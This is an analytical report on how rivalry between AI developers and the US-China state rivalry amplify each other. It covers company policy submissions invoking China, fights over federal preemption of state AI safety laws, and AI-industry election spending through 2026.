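# How competition between AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China reinforce each other

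## The company race, the state race and the links between them

The *company race* is the competition between artificial intelligence (AI) developers, whatever their country, to build the most capable systems and to win customers, capital and talent. The *state race* is the competition between the US and Chinese governments for the economic, technological and military advantage that AI may bring. The two races are linked in many ways. For example, companies invoke China when they lobby in Washington, and both governments fund, protect and direct companies they regard as their own.

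The company race is between AI companies, whatever their nationality, and the state race is between the United States and China. When OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, loses users to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that is part of the company race. If the US government then restricts DeepSeek, or gives OpenAI a contract to keep it ahead, the state race has started to affect the company race.

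### Who competes, and for what

Most of the relevant companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI researchers), Google (which owns the London laboratory DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia sells them chips. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, as well as the older internet companies Baidu and Tencent. The companies' funding varies widely. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), from the news site Transformer.

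These companies compete for revenue, investment and skilled people. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth guessed that perhaps 700 people worldwide could contribute to the leading edge of AI research. The company race has a short horizon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) notes that by 2025 developers were releasing frontier models every few months. It also cites an Anthropic pitch deck with a longer view, in which the company told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

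The state race has fewer entrants. In the United States, the White House sets policy, the Defense Department buys AI for the military, and Congress writes law and holds hearings. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, sets the overall plan. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology plans for industry. Both governments want growth, military strength and influence over the technology that other countries adopt, and their targets span years or decades.

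Some people think the state race also has an end point. They expect sufficiently advanced AI to give whoever holds it a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority large enough to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reserve the word "race" for contests with such an end point, so they don't count competition over GDP as a race. Hogarth used the word more loosely, for any rivalry in which the value of what the competitors make depends partly on their relative strength. The strict sense matters because a company could gain a decisive advantage as easily as a state could, so anyone who expects such an end point has to treat companies and states as competitors in the same race.

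### How the races connect

**From company to state.** Companies lobby for lighter rules and public money, and some lobby for limits on what China can buy. They often rely on the China argument, the claim that a policy should be adopted or rejected because otherwise China will gain or take the lead. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the defence contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that told the president "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Several developers made the China argument in their 2025 submissions to the White House. Companies also supply much of the testimony from which legislators learn what AI is. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the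 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. When an industry shapes public policy to suit itself, here by appealing to national security, this is usually called capture.

Governments can give companies money, protection or orders. Hogarth listed nine such actions, roughly from the most common to the rarest: research grants, standards, subsidised venture capital, direct investment, government purchases, vetoes on foreign takeovers, investors and partnerships, and finally nationalisation. Several were already in use when he wrote. In March 2018 Trump blocked a $117 billion takeover of the American chip designer Qualcomm, and Hogarth described the Chinese state as steering Tencent towards medical imaging and Baidu towards self-driving cars. Such companies become national champions, private businesses that a state protects or promotes because it sees their success as the nation's.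 A state enlists companies when it uses contracts, pressure or law to make them serve its strategic aims, but they do not always comply. After more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on military technology in 2018, Google chose not to renew its contract with the Pentagon.

The United States and China also react to each other's models and policies. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go while sixty million people watched live. Hogarth called it China's "Sputnik moment", and China's military held workshops on what the match implied for command decisions. In January 2025 the United States reacted to a Chinese model, R1, which DeepSeek released on the day Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump was right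 to revoke the order because it had "hamstrung" American companies.

Policies, like new models, prompt rivals to respond. The United States imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures feed each other. An essay in the magazine Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to settle because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have fared without the controls.

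AlphaGo and R1 were both company products, so in these cases governments were reacting to the company race. If a government then gives its own developers money or looser rules, the next release comes sooner and the cycle repeats. Amplification is the extra intensity each race gains because its participants react to the other race.

### Why the combination bears on unsafe deployment

Testing a model before release takes time, and a rival can use that time to ship. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to cut tests short, which the textbook chapter *AI Race*, from AI Safety Book, discusses alongside the military version of the same pressure. For states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and reject the logic that advocates of racing assume. In that logic, two actors each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of value, and if both race, each gets 2. If only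 one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing yields more whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. The numbers only show the order of preference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this logic leaves out the dangers that racing adds, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a preventive war, and the fact that one side's racing makes the other's more likely.

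Rivalry does not always lead to carelessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models technology races between states. If hostility is only moderate or the lagging state is far behind, that state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. If hostility is high and the gap is small, it cuts corners and takes the risk. The model describes incentives and does not measure how often anyone has cut a test short.

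Rivalry between states makes governments less willing to regulate the race between companies. In most industries, a government can require the same tests of every company, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by being careful. A government racing another country has a reason not to. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Each race can then serve as an excuse for the other. A company that shortens its testing can cite the national interest, and a government that drops a testing rule can cite the competitiveness of its companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Gilad Abiri, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that giving up safety oversight brings security through AI dominance. He thinks this belief fails on its own terms, because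 the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and such a brief lead cannot make up for a lasting loss of oversight. Anyone who believes that a lead of a few months could be decisive will see the same figures as a reason to hurry.

Talk of a race in one country can also make it harder to argue for AI safety in the other. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before an international AI conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended the conference. According to Transformer, she said a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, which describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

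### Where the idea comes from

The idea of an AI race between the two countries took shape in about a year. On 20 July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council justified the plan partly by saying that other governments had already made AI a national strategy.

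One of the basic principles of China's AI plan, "Market-Dominant", left the choice of technical route to companies and made the government responsible for planning, policy support and security. The plan also called for a number of world-leading "backbone enterprises", in effect national champions. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, point out that Chinese technology giants were investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The company race in China therefore began before the state formally entered it. The industry ministry followed with its own three-year plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as more immediate guidance with some measurable goals.

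American defence and technology circles took up China's 2017 AI plan at once, and within four months two Cambridge researchers were warning about the language of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that an actual race could tempt developers to skimp on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict, and that talk of a race carries risks even if there isn't one. They saw some substance behind the rhetoric, and in a single sentence they mentioned both industry laboratories competing for a limited pool of researchers and states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership.

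On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), testified to Congress after a leak of users' data. During a break an Associated Press photographer captured the notes he had left on the table. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes his planned reply if a senator asked about splitting up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." He did call Chinese internet companies a "strategic and competitive threat" aloud, as Quartz recorded in *Zuckerberg's talking points*. The notes show that he had the argument ready as a defence against antitrust action, which had nothing to do with national security, but they do not show that he thought it false. By 2019 a columnist at The Intercept was accusing Facebook and Google of using Chinese competition as a "bulwark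 against government regulation". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an August 2026 essay in which Zuckerberg still favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Hogarth's essay, published two months after the hearing, gave the pattern its name. He predicted that AI would unsettle economies and armies so much that governments would have to act, backing their own companies and competing for talent, and that state money would speed up the technology. He cites a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, compared with $1.2 billion of unclassified research spending by the US government. He thought total investment could rise ten- to a hundredfold if states invested seriously. He did not welcome any of this and hoped that AI would end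 up as a global public good. Citing Zuckerberg's notes, he also expected Washington to avoid antitrust action against Google and Amazon for fear of weakening the United States against China, but the US government sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

### Which race drives the other

People who accept that both races exist still disagree about which one supplies the force, and the answer affects what could slow them down.

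Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treats rivalry between states as more important than competition between companies. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage", that a lead of only months might decide the outcome, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to stay ahead of China. Amadori and colleagues class this view as the "dominance doctrine". If it is right, companies are mainly the means by which states compete, and restraint among companies will not last unless the United States and China also reach an agreement. Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States first make its victory certain and then offer China a deal.

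Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, now puts the companies first. Transformer reports that he and three co-authors have traced how the technology industry uses the story of a race with China to advance its own policy agenda, from military partnerships to lighter regulation. He calls the story of a race between the two countries for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become true because people act on it. His case depends partly on whether China is racing for AGI, which specialists dispute. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts that AI might at some point let a leader lock in its advantage, but he disputes the claim that the two states are already racing for it. On this view, ordinary domestic regulation could do much to slow AI development, and the China argument is mainly an obstacle to passing it. Transformer's article,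 which draws on the paper he co-wrote, makes the same case at length. It also discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the article lists among the influences on Biden-era China policy.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, holds that the company race and the state race have merged. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a "fusing of economic and national security goalposts" that brings American AI companies the patronage of their own government and possibly of many others. If the rivalry were only a pretext, it could be exposed and dropped, but a company that depends on state patronage and a state that measures its power by the company's success share an interest that would survive exposure. If the races have merged to that extent, a treaty between governments would leave the commercial pressure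 in place, and domestic rules would need the support of a government that counts the companies' lead as its own.

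## What AI companies say about China in policy submissions

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited the public to say what a national AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 responses (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard working paper, 2025). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all replied, so we can compare how six competitors used the China argument in answering the same question within a few weeks.

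The request for comments encouraged companies to talk about dominance, because Trump's executive order of January 2025 had already made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance. OpenAI quoted that policy at the top of its letter. Any company that wanted something from the plan had reason to present its request as a way of staying ahead, so talk of dominance is weak evidence of what the company believed, though the requests themselves are better evidence of what it wanted.

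### OpenAI's five requests

In its letter of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that DeepSeek's R1 was at best equal to several American models, but that its release was a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI made five requests and supported each with a separate argument about China.

OpenAI's first request was preemption. It cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. In OpenAI's view, state laws give Chinese developers an advantage because states can easily enforce them against American companies but can hardly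 enforce them against Chinese ones. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state law.

The second request was for a different export strategy. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers according to how freely they could buy advanced American chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps on how much computing power those countries could buy. China would stay in the bottom tier. OpenAI argued that China would otherwise use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, to coerce countries that need AI tools and money into adopting DeepSeek's models. To measure the strategy, OpenAI used terms from sales planning. It defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world minus China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries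 that would prefer to build on American systems. OpenAI also asked Washington to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips.

OpenAI asked the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted works as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. It argued that Chinese developers would use the data anyway, so a stricter rule would hold back American companies and do little for authors. If only American companies lost access, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI, a defendant in several of the lawsuits on this question, also asked the government to monitor the litigation and weigh in.

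The fourth request was for help with infrastructure. OpenAI said hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI projects and would go to ones "backed and shaped by the CCP" if the United States did not move fast. It asked for tax credits, loans, government commitments to buy computing capacity, and faster permits, possibly with a national security waiver from environmental review. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner.

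OpenAI pointed to China's targets for using AI in its administration, security services and military, and asked American agencies to buy AI faster. It said federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. It suggested a quicker route for companies that met criteria such as being incorporated in the United States and having their own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would easily meet these criteria, which would exclude many smaller suppliers.

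### How the six companies differ

Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March, a week before OpenAI, and Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date as OpenAI's letter. Carvão and colleagues quote the main passages from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The commercial benefits in the right-hand column follow from what each company sells, but the companies did not state them explicitly.

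| Company | Main requests | China argument | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers escape both constraints | Lower legal costs and less liability |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government testing of models; better security at laboratories | China could catch up with American chips or stolen models | Weaker Chinese competitors; test rules that rivals must also meet |
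| Google | Preemption; energy; access to data; export controls that leave room for sales abroad | A global contest that policy will decide | Foreign cloud revenue; cheaper training data |
| Meta | Preemption; no export controls on open-weight models | Such controls would favour rivals like China | Freedom to publish its models |
| Microsoft | Use of American models by defence and intelligence agencies | Threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Sales of classified cloud services |
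| Amazon | More power generation and transmission; AI infrastructure for classified work | American leadership in defence depends on it | Available power; sales to government |

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that China was close behind, but OpenAI wanted American developers to carry fewer obligations, while Anthropic wanted the government to build up its capacity to test models and to make tests compulsory if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on computing power. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reports that the company named Nvidia's H20, a chip then on sale in China. Under Anthropic's proposal, countries at high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign agreements aligning their controls with American ones. Anthropic argued that the theft of a single frontier model could undo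 the whole system of controls. Its urgency rested partly on a forecast, repeated in its public summary, that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

The two companies also disagreed on the diffusion rule. OpenAI wanted looser limits for friendly countries. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* urged the government to strengthen the rule and not delay it, because Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before its 15 May 2025 start date.

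Meta and Anthropic disagreed about open-weight models. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights. Meta, which publishes its models, said such controls would weaken the United States and presented openness as a way to spread American technical standards. IBM agreed with Meta and warned that strict rules on open models would slow America's "ability to win this technological race".

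Like OpenAI, Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, but it put much less weight on China. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasts Google's emphasis on economic growth and consistent regulation with OpenAI's portrayal of AI as a geopolitical battleground. In its own summary, Google also asked for export controls that protect national security but still let American companies sell AI services abroad.

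In most of these cases, the lesson a company drew from China's progress suited its business interests. Anthropic is a partial exception, since compulsory tests would bind it too. But the tests would be a greater burden on competitors that test less, and limits on publishing model weights would have little effect on a company that keeps its own private.

The companies also compared Chinese and American safeguards. OpenAI said that DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit identity fraud. Written answers, apparently Anthropic's, to questions that followed a House hearing on 25 June 2025 contrast American models, most of which have guardrails, with Chinese models that often lack basic safeguards, and again call for stronger export controls (U.S. Congress, 2025). This comparison is in tension with OpenAI's request for relief from state safety rules, since rules that keep American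 models safe would help preserve the advantage the companies claim. OpenAI argued that voluntary federal standards would be enough.

### OpenAI's October letter on electricity

OpenAI (2025) wrote to OSTP again on 27 October 2025, this time about an "electron gap" between the United States and China. It said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. It asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, roughly double the US figure for 2024. OpenAI's own Stargate data centre programme was aiming for 10 gigawatts in total.

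OpenAI repeated its March requests for tax credits, loans and faster permits, and added new ones. It now wanted the tax credit for chip factories to cover data centres, AI servers and parts for the grid. It also proposed a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and rare earths, and a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work. Copyright, which OpenAI had presented in March as decisive in the race, was no longer among the main headings.

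OpenAI was also more accommodating towards the states. It wrote that states could be useful "laboratories for democracy" on child safety, education and training for work, as long as the federal government alone handled national security and global competitiveness. Under its proposal, companies that worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would receive preemption of state laws. OpenAI had made a similar offer in March, but complained more then about the number of state bills.

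### What studies of the comments found

Six letters are too few to show whether industry relies on arguments about China more than other groups do. Carvão and colleagues examined the full set of responses to the White House, reading 45 closely and using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify all 10,068. Gemini assigned each comment a main and a secondary worldview from a list of six, including "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". In a test, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of organisation about 99 per cent of the time and on the worldview about 85 per cent. After discarding 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, the researchers had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals, universities and non-technology firms.

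Carvão and colleagues found that industry letters centred on American leadership, national security and innovation, while advocacy groups wrote about trust, rights and accountability. University associations also appealed to competitiveness when they asked for closer work with industry. The researchers did not count mentions of China, and their categories cannot substitute for a count. They gave Gemini "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but instructed it to label comments about a global AI race as national security hawks. Comments about competing with China could therefore be placed in either group, and the hawks also included people worried about cyberwarfare.

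The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the 755 comments from organisations and academics with the Action Plan that the White House published in July. It described trends without counting them. Some organisations backed the administration's focus on leadership, while others wanted more federal guardrails. The IAPP found that the plan went further than the comments on export controls, chip manufacturing and the Defense Department's role. At least some of the emphasis on rivalry therefore came from the administration.

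Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) reached a somewhat different result in *Whose Voice Counts?* using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mainly about what AI would do to people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing it. The plan's topics mostly matched the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Both findings can be right, because the IAPP pooled companies with universities and non-profits, while Karakanta and colleagues looked at the private sector separately. The match in topics doesn't prove that companies influenced the plan, since they and the administration could have reached the same view independently.

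Together, the studies support the claim that industry appeals to competitiveness more than advocacy groups and individuals do, but they do not show whether industry names China more often. The comments are public, so someone could find out by counting the mentions of China.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Part of the gap may arise because companies leave documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The sample covers businesses of every kind, and a comment with few citations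 can still be correct, but the result is a reason to check the factual claims in company letters.

### A self-serving argument can still be true

OpenAI would gain from preemption whether or not China is about to overtake the United States, so its interest in preemption does not refute its argument. The better test is to check which of its verifiable claims are true and whether those support its request.

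The narrowing performance gap that Abiri cites against deregulation fits OpenAI's description of a small and shrinking American lead in early 2025. But the 781 state bills cannot have caused that narrowing, because legislators had only just introduced them. A defender of preemption can reply that the bills would slow American companies in future, so the important question is how much complying with them would cost.

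OpenAI did not estimate that burden. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, because delays of months matter more in a fast-moving field and small developers have fewer lawyers. To measure the burden, researchers would need to know how many staff hours a rule takes up and whether it delays releases, and companies hold most of that information.

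The electricity figures can also be checked, but they are weaker evidence than OpenAI implied. OpenAI wrote that China accounted for more than half of global growth, then that the United States contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12 per cent is a share of China's figure, not of the world's. Capacity also differs from output, since solar and wind farms run at full power only part of the time. OpenAI's request depends on how much power American data centres lack, which a national total does not show.

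Other claims are hard to test because they predict the results of events that may never happen. If courts accept fair use, no one will learn whether the opposite ruling would have ended the race. Similarly, if Washington subsidises data centres, no one will see where the money would have gone otherwise. Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027 is easier to test because it has a date, but its claim that one stolen model could undo export controls is as hard to test as OpenAI's claim about copyright.

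DeepSeek's success can also support opposite policies. OpenAI cited it as a reason to protect fair use, and Anthropic cited it as a reason to tighten chip controls. TechTarget notes that it also shows China can innovate despite those controls. Agreeing that China is catching up therefore does little to settle what to do, which depends on how much a given rule slows American developers and how much a given control slows Chinese ones. The companies' letters offered little evidence on either.

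## How the China argument is used against AI regulation

Opponents of an AI rule can say that it is badly written or costs too much. The China argument adds that the whole country pays the cost. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer writing in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), warned that a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws could cost the United States its leadership in AI because China was rapidly closing the gap. This is a reason to drop a safety rule only if four things are true:

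1. The rule slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not face a similar delay.
3. American developers cannot soon win back the ground they lose.
4. Losing that ground does more harm than the rule would have prevented.

In most of the fights described below, the people who cited China asserted only the first claim. The argument also makes supporters of regulation look disloyal. Leach found that participants in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 portrayed alternative approaches to governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

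### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. During 2024, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, softened it by protecting smaller developers and dropping criminal penalties and a proposed state division for frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The Chamber objected to liability "regardless of culpability" and to a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

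OpenAI argued that a federal framework would protect the public and keep the United States competitive against rivals such as China, according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, on the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so relocating its headquarters would not exempt it. He added that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", Techyes reported.

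Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. China was only one of the reasons opponents gave him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and eight Democratic members of Congress among the critics. The members of Congress complained that the bill relied on testing standards still in development. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and so create a "level playing field".

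### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large tax and spending bill, and the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, as Abiri recounts. When Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, announced a hearing that month, he urged the country to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats shared the goal, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

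The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, but members were voting on the whole budget package, so the result is weak evidence of support for the ban. The Senate voted on the ban itself and removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That margin exaggerates the original opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once the ban was clearly lost. Even so, senators who wanted to beat China were not willing to take away the states' powers for that purpose. NOTUS reported that a second attempt in Congress that year also failed.

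### The executive order and the FRONTIER Act

Trump then acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC replied that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws.

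Colorado gave way in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and replaced its AI Act with a law based mainly on giving notice. EPIC said the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

In Congress, the dispute narrowed to which state laws a federal law should displace. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected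 that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

The technology industry also made a financial case for preemption. Using its own assumptions, the trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, almost all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. If only about one bill in nine passes, the 781 bills that OpenAI cited in March 2025 were a poor measure of the rules companies would face.

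The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan had begun to rewrite the bill so that federal law would override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte. Governors of both parties took a similar position. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want Washington to oversee national and international risks while states keep room to govern how people use AI.

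### Political committees and the 2026 elections

Technology investors and executives also brought the China argument into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

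The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Its leaders said the act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership" (quoted in Newsio, *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, 2025).

A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave millions to an affiliated non-profit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Executives of two competing developers were therefore funding opposite sides of the fight over regulation.

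Sledge found from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. His supporters spent about $15 million and Leading the Future about $8 million, but Bores lost, 39 per cent to 35. His loss was hardly a defeat for regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out.

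Estimates of total spending vary by date and source. CNBC used filings up to 20 October to count about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that Public First said it had spent more than $63 million.

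Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate doesn't show that its money changed many results. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help.

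Before the election, Kevin O'Leary, an investor facing local opposition to a data centre he plans in Utah, told CNN viewers that if they wanted China to lead they should "just stop building data centers", as Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* recounts. In the spring, 71 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they opposed data centres in their area, and in NBC's exit poll two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But blocking a law is easier than passing one, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56.

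### China as a reason to regulate

Some politicians cite China in support of regulation. When Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, launched his plan for AI legislation in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI". Anthropic also cited China when it asked for tighter chip controls and for government testing of models. In November 2026 members of both parties pushed to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

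Export controls on chips are meant to preserve the American lead by slowing China, so they don't require the United States to give up any domestic safety rules. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months is decisive therefore has as much reason to support these controls as to oppose state AI laws.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, it called for mandatory national regulation. The new position is still compatible with OpenAI's long-standing wish for one federal regime instead of many state ones.

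### Do rules slow American developers?

Abiri identifies three assumptions in the case for deregulation. The "durable lead" assumption is that moving faster for a short time produces a lasting advantage. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that rules cause enough delay to matter in the race. The "net strategic benefit" assumption is that being first adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

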